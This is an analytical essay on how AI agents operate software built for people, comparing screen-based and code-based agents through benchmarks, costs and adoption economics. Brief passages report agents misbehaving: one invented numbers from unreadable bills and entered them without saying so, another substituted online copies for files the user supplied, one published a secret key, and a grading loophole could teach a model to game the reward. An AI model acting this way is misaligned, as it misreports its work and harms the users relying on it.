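Economists often compare the spread of AI with the electrification of factories. In a steam-powered factory, an engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. When electric motors became available in the late nineteenth century, many owners replaced only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the motors stood in the basement near the old steam engines, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts and belts.

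This retrofit was cheap, but its benefits were limited. Fuel was usually about 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so even large energy savings mattered little. Owners gained more when they gave each group of machines a motor, and later each machine its own. They could then arrange the machines to suit the work and stop one without stopping the rest.

Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) asked why this took decades. Part of his answer, as quoted in the newsletter essay *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, was "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". The owner of an old factory had already paid for it. Adding a motor in the basement made sense if the savings covered the cost of the motor, but the savings from a new factory had to cover the whole cost of building it. Someone starting a business had to pay for a factory anyway and could design it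 around electricity.

The same reasoning supports the cost claim for organisations that already have old software. It also leads to a testable prediction that agents that use human screens should be most common in established organisations, while new firms should give machines direct access from the start. It gives less support to the generality claim, because when owners redesigned factories, they replaced one motor that drove everything with many motors that each drove one machine. The retrofit was a transitional stage, although it could be a long one, since a few older plants were still turning shafts with electric motors in the 1960s.

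People who build humanoid robots similarly argue that because stairs, door handles and tools suit the human body, a robot with that shape could work without anyone rebuilding its surroundings. The usual reply is that car makers instead rearranged the assembly line so that simple robot arms could each weld or paint the same part repeatedly. Both arguments can be right, depending on the volume of work. A factory that makes hundreds of thousands of identical cars can spread the cost of a new line over them all, but a household cannot rebuild its kitchen around a machine that empties the dishwasher. The comparison with software is imperfect, because every extra robot needs an expensive body, while a firm can start another copy of an agent at almost no cost.

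Old equipment makes rebuilding expensive, and getting approval can also be difficult. The economist Avi Goldfarb distinguishes a point solution, which puts a machine into one step of an existing process, from a system solution, which changes the process to take advantage of the machine. The clinic's agent is a point solution. Point solutions are easier to approve because they are unlikely to threaten anyone important, according to UX Magazine's *Cheap Prediction, Expensive Change*.

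Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, use a hospital example to show how internal conflict can hinder a system solution. An AI tool estimates each emergency patient's chance of having a heart attack. The hospital can give the patient a stress test for about $4,000, or go straight to a $28,000 procedure that involves inserting an instrument into the arteries of the heart. At a 15% chance, doctors and administrators both want the stress test first. At 50%, under the paper's made-up but plausible payoffs, the doctors still want the test but the administrators would rather skip it. To get the full benefit of the tool, the hospital might have to change its billing or its doctors' legal protection, and the administrators may decide the tool is not worth the conflict.

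No programmer's estimate would include the cost of this conflict, but it gives firms a reason to put agents into existing jobs and screens even where a new interface would be cheap to build. A firm that avoids the conflict may miss the larger gains. In the formal model in *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2021), dividing an organisation into independent tasks can make AI easier to adopt, but the organisation loses some of the benefit of coordinating them.

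Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, forecast that agents will start in existing workflows while people shift towards judgement and oversight, and that firms will later rebuild the work around what agents can do. The paper is mainly about agents that buy, sell and negotiate for people, but it also describes an increase in demand that the clinic example leaves out, because cheap agents make it worthwhile to do things nobody bothered with before. A clinic that once checked for overdue screenings only when a patient came in might start checking every record each week. With 2,000 patients, it would pass 11,600 runs in six weeks, after which a script would be the cheaper way to continue.

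## How do AI agents operate software made for people, and how well?

An agent's cost per run and its error rate both depend on how it works through a task, one screenshot at a time.

### Filing an expense claim

In one task from *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of computer-use agents by the research group XLANG Lab, an employee back from a business trip types "Please help me submit a reimbursement claim in the ExpenseFlow system." ExpenseFlow imitates an old company portal. The expenses guidelines are already open on the screen. The receipts are in the employee's email, the charges are in a bank account, and some personal details the form requires appear only in an earlier claim.

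The harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the AI model with the request and a record of earlier steps. *Surfer 2* (Andreux, Bakler and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent in which the model replies with a note, a thought and an action. The note might record the account code for air travel, which the model has just read in the guidelines. The thought might be that the form needs this code next, and the action might be a click at 640, 410, counted in pixels from the left and top of the screenshot. If the harness shrank the screenshot from 1920 by 1080 pixels to 1280 by 720 before sending it, it multiplies both coordinates by 1.5 and clicks at 960, 615.

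The harness waits for the program to respond (three seconds in OSWorld 2.0) and takes another screenshot. If the cursor is now in the account code field, the model types the code. If a calendar has opened instead, the click missed, and the model can close the calendar and try again. Unlike the simplest RPA bots, which click at stored coordinates, the agent works out where to click from each new screenshot.

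This continues until the model marks the claim as finished. In Surfer 2, a separate validator then compares the request with the actions taken and the latest screenshots. If a receipt is missing, the validator reports this to the agent, which resumes the task.

Knowing when to stop is difficult in this task, because an agent that submits the claim as soon as every box is full will get it wrong. A new email arrives while the agent is working and changes what the claim should include. The records also contain an inconsistency that only the employee can resolve, so the agent has to ask.

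Some agents save time by taking several actions before looking at the screen again. When Claude Opus 4.8 could group actions, it averaged about 480 actions per OSWorld 2.0 task in 103 turns. But the model has to choose the later actions in a group before it has seen the effect of the earlier ones.

### Finding the right spot on the screen

Visual grounding means turning a phrase such as "the account code field" into a position on the screen. Early web agents largely avoided this by reading the structured description of a page that the browser keeps. This worked less well when a page's meaning depended on its layout or images, and many desktop programs provide no such description.

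Another method was to draw a numbered box around each button and field in the screenshot. The model could then answer "click 7" without working out coordinates. But other software had to find the buttons and fields first, and the model could not choose one that the software had missed.

In Surfer 2, a general model decides what to click and describes it, for example as "blue submit button", and a second model, Holo1.5, which is trained to locate things on screens, returns the coordinates. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) notes that AppAgent, a smartphone agent, could identify the correct element and still fail because its position was slightly off.

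General models can now do both jobs. A language model already produces digits, so developers can train it to write screen coordinates such as "640, 410" the same way they train it to write other text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's launch announcement from September 2026, reports 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding small controls in screenshots of professional software, up from 76.9% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If a form needed 20 clicks, each as hard as those in the test, a model with a 92.7% hit rate would get them all right on the first try only 22% of the time. Most forms have bigger targets, but errors still add up over many clicks, so an agent needs to look at the screen again after it clicks.

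Google made the same change. It announced a specialised model for operating screens in *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025), and eight months later it built the ability into its main Flash model (Quiros, 2026, *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash*). A firm that buys a general model for writing or programming may therefore also get an agent that can use a screen. That could spread general agents even among firms whose software has good APIs.

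### Practising on copies of software

Developers can teach a model to use a screen by training it on recordings of people at work, but a recording of someone filling in a form correctly shows little about how to recover from a mistake. Reinforcement learning gives the model practice at recovering. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely.

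To train a model to file expense claims, a developer could build a copy of the expense portal on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can be quickly reset to its starting state. The developer would fill the copy with invented receipts and write a program that checks its database after each attempt, perhaps for exactly one new claim with the right amount, account code and receipt. Nobody has to label each click as right or wrong, and the model can submit bad claims without anyone being paid the wrong amount.

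The scoring program has to be right, because a model will learn whatever earns the reward. The OSWorld 2.0 developers looked for loopholes in their own tests. For example, one task asked for the shortest walking route. A program that checked only the places along the way would also accept a driving route, and a model trained with it could learn to ignore the word "walking".

A model trained on a single portal might just learn that the submit button is at the bottom right, which would often be wrong in other programs. Training on hundreds of different programs should strengthen skills that help in nearly all of them, such as reading labels, scrolling to find a missing field and closing unexpected windows. A developer who wants a model to cope with a customer's unfamiliar software therefore has good reason to train it this way, which produces an agent that can operate many programs.

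There is some evidence that the skills carry over. Without extra training for any of the tests, Surfer 2 completed 60.1% of tasks on desktop computers, 87.1% on Android phones and 97.1% in a test on popular websites. This supports the part of the generality claim about skills, but not the part about what firms will buy.

### From 12% to 86% on OSWorld

The best-known measure of progress is the original OSWorld, published in 2024. It has 369 tasks on real desktop systems, mostly in ordinary programs such as LibreOffice, Chrome and Thunderbird. Scripts check the result, for example by opening the spreadsheet the agent was supposed to edit. According to Zhu and Cai, people completed 72.4% of the tasks in the original study, and the best agent completed about 12.2%.

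In July 2025 the OSWorld team released a corrected version called OSWorld-Verified and began checking agents' results itself. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces these results. The table shows some of the agents that worked only through the screen.

| Date | AI model | Tasks completed | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Best agent in the original study | 12.2% | Original |
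| January 2025 | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 38.1% | Original |
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% | Verified |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | Verified |
| April 2026 | Holo3 | 80.4% | Verified |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | Verified |

The 38.1% was OpenAI's own figure. When the same model appeared on the verified list six months later, its best score was 31.3%, so the early rows aren't exactly comparable with the later ones. Scores also depend on the step limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9% of the tasks with a limit of 15 steps and 62.9% with a limit of 100. But these differences are small beside the overall rise, and agents now score well above the people in the original study.

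H Company's Holo3 is the only model in the 2026 rows built specifically for computer use. It beat every general model then on the verified list. But it specialises in operating screens, not in any one program, so to the clinic it is still a general agent.

A score of 86% on OSWorld does not mean that an agent can do 86% of office work, because the tasks typically take a person about two minutes and rarely involve more than two programs. *MyPCBench* (2026) criticises such tests for using empty desktops and usually telling the agent which program to open. A real assistant might have to order from the restaurant its user goes to every Friday, and work out which one that is from old orders or emails.

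Test computers also differ from those used for real work in ways that affect reliability. Zhu and Cai point out that published benchmarks typically leave out changing interfaces, live permissions and problems that appear only over months. They also cite research in which agents that could sometimes finish a task did much worse when they had to succeed every time. Most scores on the verified list come from a single run, so they provide little evidence of consistency.

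The average score may not be much use to a firm. If the clinic's agent failed 14% of the time, as Fable 5 does on OSWorld, each run would cost $4.60 instead of $1 under the earlier assumptions, and a script would become cheaper after about 2,400 runs. But an agent could enter follow-up dates almost perfectly and fail at editing photographs, or the reverse, so the clinic has to measure the error rate on its own task.

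### Tasks that take more than an hour

OSWorld 2.0, published in June 2026, has 108 tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. They include an expense claim, a visa application, and work in engineering and music software. A small group of trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks after learning each field from tutorials and by trying out the software. The tasks therefore imitate professional work carefully but may miss things that someone in the job would know.

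Tasks have 27 checkpoints on average. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed, while the strict score counts only tasks in which the agent passed them all. Most of the later figures in this table come from Steel.dev, a website that collects benchmark results.

| System | Strict score | Partial score | Cost per task | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 | Benchmark's developers |
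| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 | Benchmark's developers |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 | Benchmark's developers |
| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | $15.70 | Simular |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Not listed | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Not listed | Meta |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Not listed | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not listed | 72.6% | Not listed | OpenAI |

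Within a few months, the best agents went from finishing a fifth of the benchmark's tasks to about a third, perhaps somewhat more. These results should be treated with caution because Anthropic modified some of the tasks and the grading for Fable 5.1, and OpenAI used only the tasks that need no internet connection. Snorkel AI and Simular also helped create the benchmark, and Simular was testing its own product.

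Strict scoring fails a whole task for one small mistake, but it better reflects what an employer needs. An employer would still have to return an expense claim with the right receipts but the wrong amount. Simular's agent had a higher partial score than Claude Opus 5 but finished fewer tasks.

Newer models have results on a different test, Agents' Last Exam, which draws on more than 1,000 tasks supplied by experts in 13 groups of industries. Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* page lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 46.9% and Qwen 4 at 46.7% on version 1.1. These scores are less informative about how well agents operate screens, because only 34% of the public tasks have graphical software listed as the main tool.

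On OSWorld 2.0, success falls sharply as tasks get longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20 to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. Among the models whose results the developers plotted by task length, none finished more than 10% of tasks that take around 150 minutes, and none finished any task that takes longer than 163 minutes. Newer models may do better, but the decline on longer tasks is a problem for the idea of an AI agent as a drop-in worker.

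The agents lost track of instructions, missed messages that arrived during the work, guessed when they should have asked the user, and failed to check the result. They seldom had trouble using the mouse. Less than 7% of their activity went to detecting and fixing their own mistakes. Only six tasks tested whether agents asked the user when they should, so that evidence is limited, but it fits Stanford Medicine's example of the invalid order.

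An agent can also finish a task but cause damage that the task's checkpoints don't cover. For some tasks, OSWorld 2.0 includes separate checks for side effects. In one case, an agent uploaded a software project and published a secret key along with it.

### How long it takes and what it costs

Agents are now faster than people at some of this work. In OpenAI's simulation of response times, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task, and GPT-5.6 Sol took 75. The median time for a person across the full set of tasks is 96 minutes. Agents can also work overnight or run in several copies at once, so speed is probably a smaller obstacle than cost or errors.

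A finished task costs much more than an attempt. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $72.40 per attempt and finished 20.6% of the tasks, or about $350 per finished task. Simular's agent cost about $56 per finished task. A person paid $30 an hour would cost $48 for 1.6 hours. These figures leave out the work of finding which attempts failed, which could take a while when a typical failure is a nearly correct claim.

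Most of the money probably goes on the tokens the model reads. Opus 4.8 wrote about 224,000 tokens per task, which would cost only $11 even at GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million tokens written. *StateAct*, an agent that works mainly through code, cut the cost with the same model to about $7.80 a task.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, lower than Fable 5.1's and 20% below GPT-6 Astra's.

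Shorter tasks on live websites cost less, though a strong model is still expensive. In *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench*, Browser Use, which makes software for web agents, reports that Fable 5 completed 80% of 100 web tasks for $580.87, or about $7.26 per success. The company called the price "exorbitant". It would be hard to justify for copying one date into a form but might be reasonable for research that takes an employee half an hour.

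### What companies sell and what they say it is for

In October 2026, GitHub (2026) released a preview of computer use for its Copilot assistant on Mac and Windows computers. GitHub says this extends Copilot to older and GUI-only software that has no API, CLI or MCP connection, which is almost exactly the clinic's situation. Copilot asks for approval before it controls a program, although the user can allow a program permanently. The need for computer use is less clear in GitHub's demonstration, which shows an expense report in a web browser, because many online expense systems have APIs.

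Microsoft sells computer use to businesses through Copilot Studio, a product for building agents. Microsoft says early customers use agents to navigate old systems and to link steps in a process where no API exists. An agent can log in to a supplier's website and a company's ERP system every night, using stored passwords that are never passed to the AI model. Microsoft advises customers to keep RPA for stable screens and fixed rules, and to use agents where the layout changes or the decisions are more complex. This division of work is consistent with the cost model, though Microsoft sells both products and has a commercial interest in recommending both.

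Copilot Studio lets customers choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic. UiPath has also built its screen agent on other companies' general models. The agent's score on OSWorld-Verified rose from 53.6% with GPT-5 in September 2025 to 64.4% with Claude Opus 4.5 in December, with the same 50-step limit. A vendor that can improve its agent by switching to a better general model has little reason to train a narrow one of its own.

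Google suggests using Gemini's screen skills for software testing and work across professional applications. OpenAI's suggested uses include filling in online forms, updating customer records and organising calendars. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI showed reporters a video of someone directing a computer by voice, which Fortune (2026) described as seamless but staged. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a reason close to the cost claim in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*, complaining that the industry has been "bottlenecked" by people writing connectors, the software that links an AI model to another program.

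These are sales messages, so they are better evidence of what vendors expect customers to want than of how much software lacks an API. They also support the claim that working through the screen saves the trouble of setting up a connection more than the claim that it lets agents use software without an API, since the major calendar services and customer databases have had APIs for years. Whether avoiding that setup is worthwhile depends on how much worse the agent works through the screen than through code.

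## Do agents need the human interface, or do they work better through code?

Comparing a screen agent's score on one benchmark with a coding agent's score on another reveals little, because the tasks, the software and the scoring all differ. A fair comparison keeps those the same and changes only the interface.

### The same 440 tasks by screen and by command

In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 440 tasks in 18 desktop programs, such as the audio editor Audacity and the diagram editor draw.io. Each instruction described only the result, for example an audio project with three tracks named Drums, Bass and Synth. Some agents saw only screenshots and used only the mouse and keyboard. Others could make changes only through commands that the *CLI-Anything* project supplies for each program. These agents could not edit the files with their own code, because that would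 have tested their programming rather than the interface. An agent passed a task only if the final result met every check.

The best screen agent, GPT-5.4, passed 59.1% of the tasks. The best command-line agent, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, passed 48.2%, but took about three minutes per task while the screen agent took nearly eight. The gap in pass rates was wider for models tested both ways. GPT-5.4 passed 24.3% through the command line, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 55.9% through the screen and 24.3% through the command line.

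Two tasks show where each interface fails. Every screen agent added four chapter labels to an audiobook in Audacity, but every command-line agent failed because the commands could not reliably create the labels. When the task was to make a four-page diagram in draw.io, the command-line agents all passed by creating the pages, shapes and connectors directly, while the screen agents ran out of steps with most of the diagram missing.

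Zhou and colleagues found that the commands could reliably satisfy only 37.6% of the checks. In a sample of 80 tasks that the best command-line agent failed, 93.8% of the failures came mainly from missing or faulty commands. The team then had Codex add and repair commands until the commands could satisfy every check, and ran GPT-5.5 on the tasks again. The table gives the share of tasks passed for some of the programs.

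| Program | Screen (GPT-5.4) | Original commands (GPT-5.5) | Repaired commands (GPT-5.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 88.2% | 35.3% | 35.3% |
| LibreOffice Calc (spreadsheets) | 61.1% | 47.2% | 41.7% |
| LibreOffice Writer (documents) | 51.3% | 64.1% | 56.4% |
| Zoom | 70.0% | 50.0% | 95.0% |
| Obsidian and Zotero (notes and references) | 42.9% | 22.4% | 81.6% |
| All 18 programs | 59.1% | 48.2% | 69.3% |

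The rise from 48.2% to 69.3% suggests that missing commands caused some of the earlier failures, because the AI model, the tasks and the scoring stayed the same. If GPT-5.5 had been too weak to plan the work, it would have failed those tasks with complete commands too. The model still matters, because GPT-5.5 passed twice as many tasks as GPT-5.4 with the same incomplete commands.

The 69.3% is an upper limit on what better commands could achieve, because Codex had information about what the scoring program checks when it made the repairs. A developer writing commands for the clinic's record program would not know which functions next year's tasks will need. The comparison with the screen is also biased towards the commands, since Zhou and colleagues did not test the newer GPT-5.5 on the screen. The repairs did not help everywhere, and in Chrome the agent still passed only 6 of 17 tasks.

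The repairs are mixed evidence for the cost claim. An AI model wrote the missing commands, so the programming may be cheap, but it worked from an exact list of what was needed. In an ordinary office, somebody would have to draw up that list.

The screen agents had different problems. In 61.3% of 80 of GPT-5.4's failures, the agent did steps in the wrong order, left out a confirmation or stopped too early. In the rest, it could not find the right control. Zhou and colleagues gave it written directions, including the menu paths, on 176 tasks. It finished about 20% faster but passed only one more task, so finding its way through the menus was evidently not the main difficulty.

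### When both interfaces offer the same controls

If missing commands explain most of the gap, the gap should nearly disappear when the screen and the API offer the same operations. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) ran this kind of comparison in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, although the paper argues a different point. It claims that an agent trained to use software can also act in physical spaces if a program displays the space and provides controls for moving through it.

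One agent design, running on Google's Gemini Flash models, entered four competitions at a computer vision conference, and only the software it operated changed between them. In VLNVerse, the agent moved through simulated buildings to a described destination and came sixth. In DialNav, it found its way by asking a guide questions and came third. In OpenSUN3D, it marked the part of a 3D scan that someone would touch to do something, such as the handle to open a drawer, and came first. In MeViSv2, it marked described objects in a video and came second.

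Aggarwal and Welleck also gave the agent an API with the same operations as the buttons and tested it with each on a subset of tasks. Each competition has its own measure of success, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Competition | API | Screen |
|---|---|---|
| VLNVerse | 83.9 | 85.2 |
| DialNav | 67.4 | 63.4 |
| OpenSUN3D | 26.7 | 28.1 |
| MeViSv2 | 95.8 | 94.6 |

The scores differ by at most four points, and agents using the screen score higher in two of the four comparisons. So a capable agent loses little accuracy by clicking when the screen is well designed, though clicking may still take longer.

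But Aggarwal and Welleck built all four programs themselves. They gave every operation both a button and an API call, and the agent did not have to deal with outdated menus. The clinic's record program does not offer both for every operation and still has menus from 2006, so these results do not show how an agent would do on old software.

Aggarwal and Welleck also cite ApprenticeBench, a 2026 benchmark from NeoCognition, as evidence that the strongest agents now do at least as well through screens as through APIs. Their summary is a reason to expect the gap to shrink as models improve, but it is much weaker evidence than their own table because they give no scores from the benchmark and do not describe its tasks.

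### Coding agents on tasks written for the screen

Zhou and colleagues banned writing code, which made their comparison cleaner but less like real use, since a coding agent can normally write a script or edit a file. *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) reports a test of two coding agents without that restriction. The agents ran inside the computers used for OSWorld-Verified, the benchmark of ordinary desktop tasks, and were given the instructions but no special method for controlling the screen.

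Codex with GPT-5.5 completed 54.0% of the tasks, and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 completed 49.9%. The same models had scored 78.7% and 78.0% as screen agents. An audit of the coding agents' results raised their scores by about 18 points, to 71.8% and 68.5%, which left them 7 to 10 points behind the screen agents. The original scores were plausibly too low because scoring scripts written for screen agents can reject correct work done another way. The screen agents' scores were not audited and might rise too, so the true gap is uncertain. The coding agents still probably completed more than two-thirds of a benchmark designed for the screen.

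The choice of tasks can also determine which interface performs better. *OpenComputer* (2026), the collection from which Zhou and colleagues adapted their tasks, reports that screen agents passed more of 343 tasks suited to both interfaces than a coding agent that could write scripts. But when both used Claude Sonnet 4.6, the coding agent took 141 seconds per task and the screen agent took 622. On phones, *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) reports that every command-line agent beat every screen agent, in about half the steps. However, its 45 tasks were chosen to favour commands, for example by asking the agent to filter many items or combine information from several apps. The results show that commands help with this kind of work, but they don't measure how often people need it.

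### How agents and people do the same office work

In most of these experiments, agents are told which interface to use. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) studied what agents do when they can choose in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*. They hired three experienced freelancers for each of 16 tasks, including checking attendance data and designing a company's web page, and recorded their screens, clicks and keystrokes. They gave the same tasks to ChatGPT Agent, Manus and two versions of OpenHands, a coding-oriented agent. They then used software to divide the 48 human recordings and 64 agent recordings into comparable steps.

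People and agents did the work in a similar order, and 83% of their broad steps matched, but they used very different tools. People processed data in Excel and made slides in PowerPoint. The agents could all click and type too, but they wrote code in 93.8% of cases, even for design work. At a finer level of detail, the agents' steps matched 34.9% of those taken by people who used code, but only 7.1% of those taken by people who did not.

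On tasks that both the agents and the freelancers completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4.

The agents' work was much worse, with success rates 32.5 to 49.5% lower than people's. One agent could not read the numbers in images of bills, so it invented plausible ones and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it. Another had trouble with company reports the user had supplied and searched online for other copies. At $2.39 a task, an agent saves about $22, but someone paid $30 an hour would use up that saving in 45 minutes, and finding and correcting such errors could realistically take that long. Among the freelancers, those who handed whole tasks to AI tools worked 17.7% more slowly than those who used no AI, partly because they spent time checking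 and fixing the results.

These agents date from 2025, and newer ones read images much better. The tasks also partly explain why the agents preferred code. Spreadsheets, slides and web pages are files, which an agent can create with code without opening the program a person would use. Entering a date in the clinic's records is different because the result has to be in a system that someone else controls.

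### Mixing code with clicks

An agent can use both code and the human interface. *CoAct-1* (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one AI model divides up the task and gives each part to a model that writes scripts or a model that clicks. To prepare a report, the scripting model might combine the figures from ten files, and the clicking model might change a setting in a program's menu.

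On OSWorld-Verified, the system completed 35.7% of the tasks with code alone, 50.7% with the screen alone and 60.8% with both. The gain from combining them was largest in office programs, where the figures were 40.9%, 43.5% and 64.8%. Code and the screen must therefore have suited different tasks, or different parts of the same task. The code-only version averaged just over one step per completed task and the screen-only version averaged 11, but a single script can perform many actions, and the tasks completed with code alone were probably those that suited a script.

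Yutori's list shows that by August 2026, an agent using only the screen had reached 86.0% on the same benchmark, so the size of CoAct-1's gain may not apply to current models. In a more recent test, reported in *Hybrid Computer Use*, Microsoft researchers Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents choose between code, the screen and accessibility data, which are the names, values and available actions that programs supply to screen readers for blind users. With this data, an agent can press the Save button by name instead of finding it in a screenshot.

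The team ran GPT-5.4 on OSWorld tasks with all three options, then removed one at a time.

| What the agent could use | Score | Steps per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, accessibility data and screen | 65.6% | 28.6 | $2.52 |
| Code and accessibility data | 66.1% | 32.2 | $2.45 |
| Code and screen | 62.8% | 33.3 | $2.82 |

Without screenshots or a mouse, the agent scored about the same but took 12% more steps. It still relied on the human interface, because it filled in the same forms using accessibility data, which describe the buttons and fields that a designer arranged for people. The more reliable RPA bots already searched similar lists of buttons and fields. A program may also draw a chart or a custom control without describing it in the accessibility data, and the agent then needs the screenshot.

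AI models differ in how they operate a desktop. When they used either accessibility data or the screen, GPT-5.4 used accessibility data 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5 used the screen 94% of the time. The tasks were the same, so the difference probably comes from how developers trained the models.

Mixing also lowers the cost of long tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 5 with all three options finished 35.2% of the tasks at $22.67 an attempt, while an ordinary screenshot loop with the same model finished 31.4% at $28.43. GPT-6 Astra finished 32.4% at $10.03 an attempt, or about $31 per finished task. That is less than the earlier estimate of $48 for a person, but it doesn't include the cost of finding the failed attempts.

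### Necessity or fallback

*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of how developers train screen agents, argues that agents need the screen because most real systems, including old software in finance and healthcare, have no API. It estimates that 60 to 80% of business workflows are accessible only through graphical interfaces, and attributes this estimate to the 2018 article on robotic process automation by van der Aalst and colleagues. But that article's 80/20 split describes how often different types of case occur, not how much software lacks an API, so the estimate is poor evidence that agents need the screen.

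The experiments do not refute the claim either, because their designers chose software that agents could operate in more than one way. Zhou and colleagues used only programs for which commands already existed, and most of those programs are open-source, so anyone can study how they store their data. OpenComputer's comparison left out programs unsuited to the command line. Tests like these would have excluded a closed record program whose owner forbids access to the database.

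When a task ends in a file on the agent's own computer, agents often work faster through code. The screen is already closer to a fallback, for when they need to see something or no command is available. Research on screen agents has begun to take this into account. *Learn from Move* (2026) questions whether benchmarks for screen agents should keep getting longer when other interfaces can greatly simplify the work. It points to difficulties in using the screen itself, such as information that a still image does not show.

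Agents may need the screen as a fallback for a long time. A program's designers have to put nearly every function where a person can reach it, while whoever writes the commands may cover only the common ones. *CLI-Anything* notes that office suites and design programs may hide useful information behind GUI actions. An office could end up using commands for frequent tasks and the screen for rare ones, much as the cost model predicts. Better ways to generate commands, such as the proposal in *A Decade in a Day* (2026) to derive interfaces from software's release history, would leave fewer tasks for the screen.

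By contrast, if the clinic's record program has no commands and the vendor will not add any, an agent has to use the screen for as long as the clinic keeps the program.

### General agents without a screen

Agents that work through code instead of a screen are still general-purpose, because a programming language is at least as general a tool as a mouse. The coding agents in the OSWorld test used no special screen controls, yet they handled spreadsheets, email and web browsing with the same AI models developers use to write software. In *TUA-Bench and the General-Purpose Terminal Agent* (2026), a blog post about a benchmark of 120 tasks unrelated to coding, the best agent scored 65.8% by typing commands.

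Agents performed more evenly across kinds of work when they used the screen. In Zhou and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 using the screen passed between 42.9% and 88.2% of the tasks in each of the 12 kinds of work, while GPT-5.5 using the original commands passed between 9.8% and 100%. A firm that wants one agent for everything may value that evenness, particularly if nobody has time to check which commands are missing.

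This weakens the generality claim. If general agents can do much of the same work through code, the need to operate human interfaces cannot be the whole reason firms would choose them. The claim could still hold for offices that rely on closed systems, where code has nothing to connect to.

General agents and narrow tools can also be used together. In the video competition, Aggarwal and Welleck's general agent did well partly because it had a narrow tool to operate. The agent chose which objects to mark, and a specialised model inside the software traced their outlines and followed them from frame to frame.

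## Why are agents also being put into jobs, mailboxes and phone calls?

A screen gives an agent access to a clinic's programs, but operating them is only part of a receptionist's job. A receptionist might take twenty minutes a day to enter follow-up dates, and spends the rest of the day on phone calls, late patients and letters from insurers. The receptionist may also know things nobody has written down, such as that one specialist's office often faxes the wrong patient's results, or that a certain doctor will see an urgent case at lunchtime. The job is itself a human-shaped interface, because people send the receptionist work in whatever form they like and expect it to be sorted out.

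### What a job contains besides tasks

Most of the tests described so far give the agent a task without a workplace. *Harder Than the Task* (2026), a paper on the difference between technical and organisational difficulty, counts a test as organisational if it puts the agent in a workplace, or among others whose roles, decisions, information or interests matter. Several tests published in autumn 2026 try to create such settings, and their designs show roughly what a job adds to a task.

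An employee has to notice work as well as do it. If a patient writes "I can't do Tuesday after all", a receptionist knows to move the appointment without being asked. *AutoBuddy* (2026) gives an agent the mail, chat, calendar and files of one employee in a simulated organisation, and the agent has to find the tasks itself.

Work in a job also depends on what happened before. *WorkWorlds* (2026) criticises two earlier simulated companies for containing only the systems and data their tasks need, with no record of past operations and no employees who see things differently. Both also set up a fresh environment for each task, so an agent that misfiled a document on one task would never have to find it on the next. In *OfficeTown* (2026), files, messages and decisions persist and shape later assignments. Simulated professionals delegate work to assistants, review the results and ask for revisions.

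A screen agent that enters dates perfectly could still fail in a job role, where the next message could be about anything. Handling that work takes broad skills, so job roles seem to favour general agents more strongly than screens do.

Vendors can also charge more for a product they present as a worker, because buyers compare its price with a salary rather than with the price of other software. A clinic considering an AI receptionist, for example, would compare it with a full-time receptionist, who at $30 an hour costs about $62,400 a year before benefits. That is probably much more than the clinic would consider paying for another piece of office software.

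But it is hard to save on wages by automating part of one person's job. If an agent takes over 40% of the work of a clinic's only receptionist, the clinic still needs someone at the desk, and it saves nothing on wages unless it cuts that person's hours. If an agent took over the same share of work at a call centre with 500 people doing similar jobs, the centre could manage with about 300. So the offer should appeal most to employers with many people in the same job, who also have enough volume to justify paying for scripts and APIs.

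### The case for a drop-in worker

The best-known argument that AI will enter firms through job roles comes from *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), an essay by a former OpenAI employee. It says that chatbots in 2024 had no information about the company, like a clever new hire five minutes after arriving, and could reason usefully for only the equivalent of a few minutes. They also could not use a computer as a person does, for example to join video calls or email people. Aschenbrenner expected developers to fix all of this by about 2027, producing an agent that a company could take on like a new employee and leave to work alone on a large project for weeks.

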